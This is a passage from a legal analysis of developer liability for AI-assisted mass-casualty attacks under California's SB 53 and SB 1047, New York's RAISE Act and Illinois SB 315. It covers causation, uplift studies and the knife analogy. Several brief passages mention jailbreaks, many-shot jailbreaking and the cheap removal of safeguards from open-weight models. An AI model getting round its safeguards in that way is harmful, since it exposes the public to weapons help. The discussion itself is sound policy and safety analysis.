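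The exclusion still has gaps. If someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the developer of a later model could claim the exclusion even though the information came from AI. A program that designs only proteins may not be a foundation model either, because it is not meant for general use, so information it makes available to everyone might count as public.

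Despite the exclusion, a developer could still claim that its model would not materially contribute to an attack because criminals already have a rival model that is just as good. This argument is weaker under SB 53, since the legislature would have had little reason to rule out rival models in the exclusion if developers could still rely on them under the general definition. In a private negligence suit, however, a court applying the but-for test would normally consider the help the attacker would have found elsewhere, including from a rival's model.

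### Harm done with other software

Both texts also exclude some harm done by a model together with other software. SB 1047 would have excluded such harm unless the model materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to cause or materially enable it. SB 53 excludes it unless the model materially contributed to the harm itself.

The change matters if the other software was already dangerous but too difficult for the attacker to use. Suppose he has a specialist program for designing toxic chemicals but can't operate it, so he connects a frontier model that runs it for him. The model has not made the program any better at chemistry, so the model's developer could have argued for the exclusion under SB 1047. The attorney general would have answered that the program had no practical ability to cause harm until the model ran it. Under SB 53 this argument wouldn't arise, because the model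 plainly contributed to the harm.

If the model had only turned the program's results into a table, SB 53's exclusion would apply. But the exclusion would make little difference, because a trivial contribution would not satisfy the main definition.

### When a material contribution fails the but-for test

A model can considerably increase the number of successful attacks without being the likely cause of any particular one. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding without the model, and the model multiplies that chance by *r*. His chance rises from *p* to *rp*, so the share of successful attacks due to the model is (*rp* − *p*)/*rp*, or 1 − 1/*r*.

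The table shows the results for 100 attempts if attackers working without the model succeed 10 percent of the time.

| Multiplier (*r*) | Successful attacks | Successes owed to the model | Share owed to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.4 | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

If *r* is 1.4 and each attack kills 120 people, the model accounts for 480 deaths. Few people would call that immaterial. But the families from any one attack could show only a 29 percent chance that it would have failed without the model. In *Leyva v. Garcia* (2018), which the Judicial Council of California quotes, the Court of Appeal required a judge to rule for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". If the families had no other evidence, all 14 groups of families would lose, and the developer would pay nothing. With this evidence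 alone, they could win only if *r* were greater than 2.

The model's share of successes does not depend on *p*, but the size of the danger does. If attackers working alone succeeded once in a million attempts, and the model raised this to ten in a million, it would be responsible for 90 percent of successes. The families of anyone killed would have strong evidence of but-for cause. A developer deciding beforehand whether the risk was material would also have to estimate how many people were likely to try, and might reasonably conclude that no attack would ever succeed.

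The formula assumes that the model never ruins an attack that would have succeeded without it, but a model might confidently give bad advice. Suppose that, of the ten attackers who would have succeeded alone, two fail because of the model's bad advice. If there are still 14 successes, six of them, or 43 percent, happened because of the model. The true share can therefore be higher than 1 − 1/*r*.

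Evidence about the particular attacker could also change the result. The man in the hypothetical had already failed on his own, and his conversations might show that the model corrected the mistake that had stopped him. A jury could find but-for cause on that evidence even if the average multiplier for all attackers was 1.4. The families would probably need expert witnesses to explain the biology.

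The comparison must also match the claim. If the developer's fault was a missing filter, the relevant multiplier compares the model as released with the same model plus the filter. Suppose the model triples an attacker's chances of success, but would have multiplied them by 2.5 with the filter. The missing filter then multiplied the attacker's chances by only 1.2 (3 ÷ 2.5), so 17 percent of successes are attributable to it.

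### What the studies have measured

Researchers try to estimate uplift by giving one group access to a model and another group only the internet, then comparing the two. This is close to the comparison in SB 53's exclusion for public information, as long as the second group does not read AI-written summaries in its search results.

The most relevant study is a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on tasks that together represented part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They registered the plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

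In the trial, 5.2 percent of participants with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people versus five. These numbers are too small to show that AI made novices worse at the tasks, or to rule out a considerable benefit.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from individual tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would have made success less likely, while at the high end it would account for 62 percent of successes, enough to pass a more-likely-than-not test. A court therefore could not determine from this trial whether these models meet that test.

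A model's effect on one task can also differ from its effect on a whole attack. If an attack required three independent tasks and a model multiplied the attacker's chance of completing each by 1.4, it would multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.7, and 64 percent of successes would be due to the model. The completion rates in the trial show no sign of such an effect, but the trial had too few successes to be strong evidence either way.

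Computer-based studies have found larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks, none of which required handling living cells. Answering correctly is much easier than building a working weapon, so the figure should not be treated as a multiplier for successful attacks. If it were one, 76 percent of those attacks would be attributable to AI. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

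*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons published since 2023. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift, one of them an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. An Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten showed a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be reliable. A later controlled trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios measure performance on a set exercise, not the chance of a successful attack, so they do not establish that Opus 4 passes the but-for test and Sonnet 4 fails it.

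The models in the laboratory trial were also more than a year old by December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports newer evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much a current model could help a biology graduate.

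Under SB 53, studies of this kind can make a risk foreseeable, but no result automatically makes a contribution material, because the act sets no numerical threshold. Different parts of the definition may call for different evidence. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. These scores suggest that a model can give "expert-level assistance", even if a trial has not shown that novices can use that assistance to produce a virus.

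A developer must also be careful about how it describes a weak result. Suppose its trial had ten participants and found no significant difference. The developer could accurately publish that finding with the sample size, but if it announced that the model "provides no uplift", the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading. The developer would defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith, which would be hard to maintain if its own scientists had warned that the trial was too small.

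The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, is more careful. The company tested whether novices planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus got more help from an early version of its Beam model than from Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful laboratory protocol should contain. Reflection acknowledged that the small trial did not produce a statistically significant result, covered only one virus and involved no laboratory work. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

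The choice of Kimi K3 as the baseline is a larger problem for anyone applying SB 53. Because Kimi K3 is a foundation model, comparing Beam with it cannot show that Beam's answers are publicly accessible under the act. A comparison with a rival can still help a company estimate how much a release would change the world, and it may be relevant to but-for cause in a lawsuit. But such comparisons can also hide a steady increase in danger. If ten successive models each multiplied an attacker's chances by 1.1 over the one before, every developer could report a small difference, even though the last model would have multiplied the attacker's original chances by about 2.6.

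## Is a frontier model like a kitchen knife?

If a man stabs his neighbour with a kitchen knife, the police arrest him, and nobody expects the knife maker to pay damages. Opponents of frontier AI laws often argue that the law should treat AI developers like the knife maker. They are largely right about most crimes that people commit with a model's help. The comparison is much weaker when a model gives expert help with a weapon that could kill hundreds of people and the model's developer could have prevented that help.

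### Who has made the comparison

There is little record of anyone making the knife comparison itself. In the debate over SB 1047, it appears in reader comments on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. One reader contrasted a knife, which can cut bread or kill someone, with a Kalashnikov rifle, and asked which was more like AI. Another answered "A knife 100%", and a third preferred a comparison to nuclear technology. One commenter thought legislators should start writing rules now, while AI was still just a knife.

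Named opponents mostly compared models to tools other than kitchen knives. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission to the bill's authors dated 29 April, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. He argued that nobody who makes such a general tool can ensure that it never does harm, and that only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to be liable for it.

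Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online course company Coursera, compared AI models to electric motors. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter he wrote after a key Senate vote in May 2024, he pointed out that a motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. In TIME that August, he added that a computer maker cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack into a bank, and that a pencil maker cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech.

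Other opponents made the same point about responsibility. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) quotes a June letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator. The letter, which more than 100 start-ups signed, placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, written while New York's RAISE Act was pending, compares the bill to blaming Ford because someone drove one of its trucks to a crime scene.

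The closest analogy to the kitchen knife is the hammer in Matt Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as state legislatures opened their 2025 sessions. Perault observed that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not separately regulate how companies make hammers.

Someone who compares a model to a knife may mean that the product is not defective, that its maker owes no duty to the victims, that the criminal's choice is the only legal cause of the harm, or that the law should regulate how people use tools rather than the tools themselves. These claims need separate answers, because a developer could be right about one and wrong about the rest.

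### A product that works as intended

A sharp knife is not defective just because it can cut people. Some states ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, and a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* endorses this test for AI. A kitchen knife passes easily because buyers want it sharp and no manufacturer knows how to make a blade that cuts meat but not people.

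A frontier model may differ from a kitchen knife because developers can train it to refuse questions about nerve agents and still let it help with chemistry homework. If a filter would have stopped the man in the opening hypothetical and wrongly blocked one in 10,000 legitimate chemistry questions, a model without that filter looks more like a power saw without a guard than a sharp knife.

The families might still be unable to use product liability law, which courts developed for physical goods. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) noted that courts had not applied it to pure speech, and much of what a model produces is text. Negligence law does not depend on whether that text counts as a product. It also covers the theft of a model's weights, where the complaint is about how the developer stored the weights, not how it designed the model.

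### A duty to strangers

Makers and sellers of ordinary tools rarely owe a duty to the victims of their customers' crimes. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the Restatement (Third) on this point. Courts have traditionally regarded the retail sale of cars and firearms as socially acceptable, and have ruled, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have valid driving licences. Under the Restatement, judges should consider public policy before letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened its customers.

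Ng's motor analogy also has some legal support. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which Ramakrishnan cites, the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of sound component parts liable for dangers in other companies' products. One reason was that these makers probably could not insure against unknowable hazards. A motor maker does not know whether its motor will end up in a blender or a bomb, and the motor works the same way in either.

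But these protections depend on what the supplier sells and what it knows about the buyer. Under section 390 of the Restatement (Second), a supplier can be liable for the resulting harm if it knows, or should know, that the recipient is likely to use the product dangerously. For example, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting that he is about to kill his wife cannot rely on the general rule about knives.

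Suppliers of explosives and drugs have even less protection. In *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Co.* (1975), a federal appeals court allowed a negligence claim against a company accused of selling chemicals to a firm that it knew was using them in illegal firecracker kits. Criminal law makes a similar distinction. In 1940, the US Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as conspirators merely because they knew about the distilling. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The court explained that restricted drugs, unlike sugar, are inherently capable of harm, so a seller has more reason to notice a suspicious order. The conspiracy cases do not settle what a careless AI company owes, because conspiracy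 requires intent, but they show that the law does not treat all suppliers like knife makers.

A model can resemble either sugar or morphine, depending on the request. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay simply for releasing a model that teaches well. Step-by-step help with a nerve agent is closer to morphine, because few people have an innocent need for such help.

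A company that hosts a model may also be able to recognise a dangerous user. Fortune (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Google flagged the account of a man named Gavalas for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. The allegation is unproven, and a flag for sensitive content is not the same as evidence of a planned crime. But the developer of a hosted model has a written record of what the customer said and keeps supplying the service after each warning, whereas a shopkeeper sells a knife once, perhaps after a brief conversation.

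Ramakrishnan cites Ng as an example of the view that the maker of a general model should never be liable for misuse, and calls that view "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He does not say exactly how far liability should extend. He accepts that judges may often need to dismiss weak claims early so that developers do not withhold useful abilities for fear of lawsuits.

### The criminal's own choice

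Courts reject claims against ordinary knife makers and sellers mainly because selling knives is not careless. A stabber's free choice does not always make him the only legal cause of the injury. The shouting man chooses to kill as freely as any other killer, yet the shopkeeper who sells him the knife may be liable.

The same reasoning applies to a model. A developer that took reasonable care doesn't need to argue that the user was the sole cause. Under the rules on superseding causes described earlier, the user's decision to attack is usually a poor defence if the developer carelessly made a foreseeable attack possible. Ramakrishnan quotes *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court rejected "automatic liability" for possessing a dangerous but legal item that someone else then uses illegally, which leaves room for liability based on fault.

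A developer has a better argument against liability when the user jailbroke the model. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* and *Operational Agency* (2026) both accept that a user who manipulates a model might be a superseding cause, but add that the developer may still be liable if it carelessly left its system easy to exploit.

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer that cited a jailbreak as a defence would have to prove who the user was, that this user had jailbroken the model, and possibly that the developer's safeguards had been sufficient. If courts required proof about the safeguards, they would mostly be asking again whether the developer had been careless.

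Holding the developer liable does not excuse the criminal. The University of San Diego (2025) published a letter supporting AB 316, a California bill about defences that blame an AI system's own autonomy. The letter points out that makers and users of machines both have reason to be careful because either may have to pay. The letter was not about misuse, but the point applies here too.

### Rules for uses or for tools

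The argument that law should govern uses is about what legislators should do, so it does not depend on existing liability rules. Ng distinguishes a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. He argues that safety is a property of the application, an idea he credits to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. For example, an inspector cannot tell whether a blender is safe by looking only at its motor. Ng therefore wants legislators to target uses such as sexual deepfakes and fake product reviews, while Howard suggested rules for AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

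Perault relies more on history, noting that American law regulated browsers and websites but not the technical protocols that carry web pages and email. He recommended training prosecutors to handle crimes involving AI instead of writing rules about how companies build models. His a16z colleague Martin Casado told an audience in December 2024 that developer liability would depart from "30 to 40 years of policy" on software, although he allowed that "maybe" it would be worth doing for AI (Fortune (2024)). a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* also argues that rules about development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon obsolete.

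However, governments have often regulated the making of dangerous things. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares AI with steam boilers and food, which governments began to regulate after disasters. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, Gary Marcus replied to Ng and other critics that people take liability for granted in cars, aeroplanes and medicine. Ng's own example weakens his argument, because a guided bomb contains explosives as well as a motor, and governments restrict explosives before anyone uses them.

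Rules about use also work best when the user has something to lose. A hospital that misuses a diagnostic model can pay damages and wants to keep its licence. A longer sentence will not deter a man who plans to die while releasing a biological weapon, and his estate will not compensate the victims' families. Only the developer or another supplier can take precautions that don't depend on his fear of punishment.

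Besides regulating models or their uses, legislators can regulate the companies that develop the models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes this approach for large AI developers. SB 53 partly follows it, because its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue as well as on the computing power used to train its models.

### How a model differs from a knife

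The most obvious difference is scale. A common but debated formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* repeats, treats conduct as negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the benefit of taking the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would remove a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack, and each life is valued at $10 million. If the attack would kill 120 people, the expected loss is only $120,000 a year, so leaving out the safeguard is not negligent under the formula. If it would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and leaving out the safeguard is clearly negligent.

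Opponents reply that a general-purpose model has far more good uses than bad ones. That is true, but a court should count only the benefits that the precaution would remove. A filter for questions about nerve agents would not take away medical advice or translation. The reply is stronger against broad precautions. a16z warns that a company trying to nearly eliminate its risk might refuse whole categories of questions or make its answers generic. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that under strict liability, a developer might make its model refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine because a few people would use the answer to harm themselves.

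Unlike a knife, a model can also supply expertise. A user may learn from it why the last attempt failed, although trials have not settled how much this helps a novice in a laboratory. Textbooks and teachers supply expertise too, and the law seldom blames them for what their readers and students do. In the worst cases, a model's help differs from theirs because it is specific to the crime and responds to the criminal's own mistakes.

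Opponents have a stronger argument when they say nobody can predict everything a model will do. Ng cited research by Anthropic's Cem Anil and collaborators on "many-shot jailbreaking", an attack that worked on leading models and was hard to defend against. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. In reply, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that even the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard did not require certainty.

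Unpredictability can also be an argument for holding developers liable. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI starts from the same premise, that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, and concludes that developers should pay for the harm even if they were careful. Ordinary negligence law falls between these positions, because it holds developers responsible for dangers they should have found but not for those that no reasonable test would have revealed.

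Testing makes more of a model's dangers predictable. An AI company can learn that its model helps amateurs with one dangerous virus but not another and adjust its safeguards before release, whereas a knife maker learns nothing useful by testing whether its knives can kill. But test results can also become evidence against the company, and Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating risks or disclosing them. a16z also argues that a developer should not face more liability for trying to anticipate misuse. A legal duty to test or some protection for honest reports could reduce this problem.

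Perhaps the clearest difference is that a developer keeps control of a hosted model, while a knife maker cannot alter a knife after a shop has sold it. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* accepts that a developer may not be responsible when someone retrains a model on their own computer to misuse it. But it notes that nearly everyone uses models through a website or app from a company that "wholly controls" them.

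Opponents answer that this doesn't help once the weights are public. Ng acknowledged that no defence was known against retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. Brookings, which was defending SB 1047, reported that this took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the leading open models of 2024. An open model therefore resembles a knife in one important way, because its maker no longer controls it. But the developer chose to give up that control and usually had time to test the model first.

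### The cost to open research

Restricting open-weight models harms legitimate users in a way that a ban on selling knives to dangerous customers does not. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to Senator Wiener predicting that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for downstream misuse. Smaller companies would then lose access to systems they could not afford to build. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 would cripple academic research because students learn by studying open-weight models. She blamed the bill's shutdown requirement in particular, but that requirement did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

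The wider concern about research is still serious. Ramakrishnan explains that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, often requires access to the weights. Open release can also reduce the market power of a few large companies.

Brookings replied that SB 1047's effect on open release mattered only where tort law did not already require similar care, though a company may pay more attention to a written duty that an attorney general can enforce. Neither side's argument about the law's drawbacks depends on whether models are like knives. A court or legislature would have to compare the research lost with the attacks prevented, and the result will vary by model.

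### How much of the comparison the statutes accept

The statutes already treat models like knives for most crimes. If someone uses a model to plan a burglary, write threatening letters or poison one person, the harm is far below the thresholds in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. Those laws also exclude risks from information that is already public and require a material contribution to the harm.

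Alliance for the Future's comparison with a Ford truck therefore exaggerated what the RAISE Act would do. A truck can take a criminal to the scene, but it does not give him expert help with a chemical weapon. The group also wrote that developers would have to prove they were not responsible, but under the version that passed in June 2025, the attorney general would presumably have had to prove the case against them. The truck comparison fits SB 53 even less well, because that act penalises a developer for its own false statements and broken commitments, not for a customer's crime.

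Some opponents accept more of this approach than their analogies imply. a16z would presume that users are liable for what they ask a model to produce, with exceptions for cases such as a developer intentionally designing a product to do wrong. But it also says any statutory duty of care should apply only where the developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm and "meaningfully contributed to it". SB 53's terms, "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute", are similar, even if a16z would still object to rules about development.

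Martin Ebers, a law professor, criticised the RAISE Act in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* because it placed every duty on the original developer. He argued that companies that modify or deploy a model can often better judge the risks of a particular use. But he supported some basic duties for developers, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses and screening prompts to prevent help with bomb-making. By supporting these duties, Ebers gave up much of the comparison between a model and a simple tool, because hammer makers aren't expected to screen their customers' plans.

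The statutes do reject the idea that law should regulate only uses, since they require developers to act before anyone has misused a model.

### Three kinds of model

How far the comparison holds depends on what the model can do and who controls it.

| Claim | Low-hazard model | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is not defective | Usually right | Doubtful if a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the misuse | Doubtful if safer training would have worked; otherwise the dispute is about publishing it at all |
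| The maker owes victims no duty | Usually right, unless the developer can see that a user is dangerous | Weak, especially after a warning | Weak for the decision to publish; stronger for what happens afterwards |
| The criminal is the sole legal cause | Wrong as a general rule, but the developer seldom needs it | Weak if the misuse was foreseeable | Weak if the misuse was foreseeable, though a skilled modification may help the developer |
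| Law should govern uses, not tools | Persuasive | Persuasive for ordinary crimes, weak for mass-casualty weapons | The same, but the cost to research is a reason for caution |

Suppose a fraudster uses a small email-writing model to send 10,000 fake invoices. The model cannot tell a fake invoice from a real one, and a rule against writing invoices would harm honest businesses. The developer is much like a pencil maker. If the developer hosts the model and a bank reports the fraudster's account, the developer becomes more like a shopkeeper who has heard a customer make a threat.

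A frontier developer that hosts its model has the weakest claim to be treated like a knife maker. If it knows the model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, it can restrict those answers without closing the service to everyone else. It may still win a lawsuit by showing that its safeguards were reasonable and that an unusually skilled attacker got past them.

Open-weight models are harder to judge because the dangerous ability may also be useful for defence. Ramakrishnan argues that publishing models that are good at hacking may become desirable, because they could help more people find and fix weaknesses than exploit them. He quotes an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that Chinese open-weight models would match Anthropic's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Once such models are common, publishing one more adds little danger. The same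 argument is less convincing for biological weapons. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer. A developer would therefore need a much better reason to publish the first model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

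## Do these laws take away the superseding-cause defence?

None of these laws abolishes the superseding-cause defence, the argument that a criminal's own act relieves an earlier careless party of liability. In an attorney general's action under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the Illinois act, the defence rarely matters because the state can win without proving that anyone suffered harm. A developer sued for negligence by victims' families can still raise the defence, but these laws create evidence that makes the defence harder to prove. The question is more difficult for SB 1047 because most of its penalties would have depended on actual harm or an imminent threat.

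### Savings clauses and the clause on blaming others

All five texts contain nearly the same savings clause, a provision that leaves other law as it was. Under the clause in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the act's duties add to any duties under other law, courts may not read the act as relieving anyone of those other duties, and the act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

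The first two parts matter most to the families. A developer cannot defeat a negligence suit merely by showing that it published and followed a framework, although a jury could treat this as evidence of care. These parts refer to "other law" without the word "existing", so they would also cover a duty that a court first recognised in 2028.

The clause mentions duties, obligations, rights and remedies, but not defences. The families could argue that legislators meant to protect only injured people. The developer would answer that raising a defence is a right under existing law, and that an act which does not mention a defence leaves it in place. The developer has the better argument, because courts usually expect legislators to be clear when they abolish a long-standing defence.

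The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* addresses this expressly. Under section 1427(3), nothing in the article prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The man in the opening hypothetical is a "person", a company that removed the model's safeguards is an "entity", and a sudden change of wind that carried his weapon into a crowded street could be a "factor".

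This clause preserves the developer's argument but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, because the common law still determines whether a foreseeable crime breaks the chain of causation. The clause mentions only large developers, but smaller ones can raise the same defence under ordinary law.

The 2025 version of the clause began "Nothing in this subdivision", but the subdivision contained only that sentence. Read literally, the clause did not stop the rest of the act from taking away the developer's argument, though a court would probably have treated this as a drafting slip. The 2026 amendment changed "subdivision" to "article", so the clause now applies to the whole act, including its reporting duties and penalties.

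The amendment also dropped the 2025 clause's reference to harm from "a violation of this article". If a developer broke a promise in its framework and an attacker then killed nine people, the old wording would have covered the deaths, but the new wording might not. The change probably has little effect, because the common-law defence does not depend on the clause.

California's SB 53 and the enrolled version of its SB 1047 have no clause preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, a version from before final passage, has no such clause either, although it bars private rights of action in nearly the same words as New York's act. These omissions are unlikely to hurt developers, because legislators need to preserve a defence expressly only if something else in the law threatens it.

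| Text | Savings clause | Private suit under the act | Clause on blaming others | Must the state prove harm to win a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Sections 22606(e) and 22608 | No express bar | None | For the safety duties, harm or an imminent threat |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (replaced) | Sections 1422(4) and 1423 | Expressly none | Limited to "this subdivision" | No |
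| SB 53 | Section 5(c) | No express bar, but only the attorney general can recover penalties | None | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | Section 1424 | Expressly none | Covers "this article" | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Section 30 | Expressly none | None in the engrossed text | No |

### The attorney general's action under the enacted laws

Suppose a large developer had switched off the screening it promised in its framework when the man got the help he needed. Under all three enacted laws, the state can win a penalty by proving only that the developer broke that promise. A superseding cause breaks the link between careless conduct and harm, but the state does not have to prove that link here.

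New York's clause on blaming others does not change this, because it concerns responsibility for "harm, injury or damage", not for a broken promise. The clause may help the developer when the court sets the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The attorney general would point to the 120 deaths. The developer would reply that the man chose to kill those people, and that the court should consider only how seriously the company departed from its framework. None of the acts specifies whether severity includes the consequences of a violation. A court would probably consider both the deaths and the departure from the framework, so the attacker's role could reduce the penalty but not eliminate it.

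The defence is also a weak excuse for failing to report an attack. Developers must report harm that results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with making a weapon, which nearly always means help to a human attacker. If the harm counted as resulting from the attacker's crime instead, developers would have almost no weapons attacks to report. The rule on stolen weights likewise assumes that a criminal was involved, since it applies to a theft that "results in" death or injury.

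SB 53's savings clause also leaves an attorney general free to sue under other laws, as California has done against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If such a suit concerned a customer's crime, the superseding-cause defence would apply as usual.

### Would "materially enabled" have replaced proximate cause?

Under SB 1047, a developer facing a penalty for a user's attack would certainly have argued that the user's crime broke the chain of causation. The attorney general could have replied that the phrase "materially enabled" replaced proximate cause, the common-law limit on which causes carry liability.

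Courts presume that legislators who write about causation mean ordinary common-law causation, including its limits. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court applied this presumption to a federal false-advertising law that did not mention proximate cause. California courts similarly do not assume that legislators meant to overturn settled legal principles unless the legislators expressed or necessarily implied that intention.

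*CSX v. McBride* (2011) shows how a law's wording can overcome the presumption. A 1908 federal law makes railroads liable for injuries to their workers "resulting in whole or in part" from the railroad's negligence. A locomotive engineer sued CSX after injuring his hand at work. CSX wanted the judge to tell the jury that its negligence had to be a proximate cause of the injury. The judge instead told jurors that it was enough if the negligence played any part, "no matter how small". The Supreme Court approved this instruction by five votes to four. The majority relied on the law's wording, its purpose of helping injured workers, and decades of earlier decisions. The dissenting justices thought Congress had not clearly rejected proximate cause.

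California's attorney general could have made a similar argument about "enabled". SB 1047 referred to harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model. The first critical harm in the bill was the creation or use of a weapon of mass destruction, and the person who made or used the weapon would nearly always be someone other than the developer. Courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant, and "or materially enabled" would have had almost no effect if that person's crime automatically relieved the developer of liability.

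The developer would have pointed to the penalty clause, which used only "causes". Legislators used the broader phrase in the definitions and most of the duties, so they presumably meant something narrower when they left it out of the penalty clause.

*Burrage v. United States* (2014) gives this argument some support. A federal law imposed a longer sentence on a drug dealer if death "results" from the drug. The Supreme Court required proof that the buyer would have lived without the heroin, even though an expert had called it a contributing factor. It noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. But the case concerned factual cause and a criminal sentence, so it would have been only an indirect guide to whether a user's crime relieves an AI developer of liability.

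The developer could also have cited Calvin, who wrote on behalf of a sponsor that the August amendments showed no intention to override the "background standard" of ordinary tort law. Courts usually give little weight to what a bill's private supporters thought it meant. Calvin's example also concerned factual cause, because the attacker got no help from the model. It does not settle what happens when an attacker commits a crime with the model's help.

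*McBride* would have been of limited help to the attorney general. SB 1047's word "materially" excludes small contributions, whereas the railroad statute's phrase "in whole or in part" includes them. Congress had also taken several other common-law defences away from railroads, while SB 1047 took none away expressly and had two savings clauses. Even in *McBride*, the worker had to prove that the railroad was careless, which depends partly on what the railroad could foresee.

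A court would probably have given the two phrases different roles. "Materially enabled" would have prevented a developer from arguing that it had no duty under the bill to guard against a user's crime. "Causes" would have kept the proximate-cause requirement, and with it the superseding-cause defence, when the state sought a penalty for harm. The defence would usually have failed anyway, because the crime would have been the kind the developer was supposed to guard against, as when a developer skipped its tests for biological weapons and a user then made one with the model.

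The choice between the two phrases would have mattered more for other crimes, because the penalty clause covered even a single death. Suppose a developer neglected its security, a thief stole the weights, and a buyer used the model to find and kill his former wife. If the court had required proximate cause, the developer could have argued that the security rules were meant to prevent catastrophes, not this murder. If "materially enabled" had replaced proximate cause, the court would have asked only how much the model helped the killer.

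The position on damages was less clear. The clause allowing the attorney general to seek "monetary damages" had no causal wording, so the state could have argued that the broader phrase applied. The developer would have replied that damages compensate for loss that a violation caused. The common-law presumption favours the developer here too.

### Negligence per se in the families' suit

None of the enacted laws lets the families sue for a violation of the act itself. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule this out. SB 53 does not, but in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) the California Supreme Court required clear signs that legislators intended to create a private right to sue. SB 53's text suggests they did not, because only the attorney general can recover its penalties, whereas its whistleblower provisions refer to lawsuits by employees and allow employees who win to recover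 lawyers' fees.

The families would therefore sue for ordinary negligence, and a breach of the act might help them through negligence per se. Under this rule, breach of a safety statute establishes negligence or raises a presumption of it. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

- the defendant violated a statute or regulation;
- the violation proximately caused the injury;
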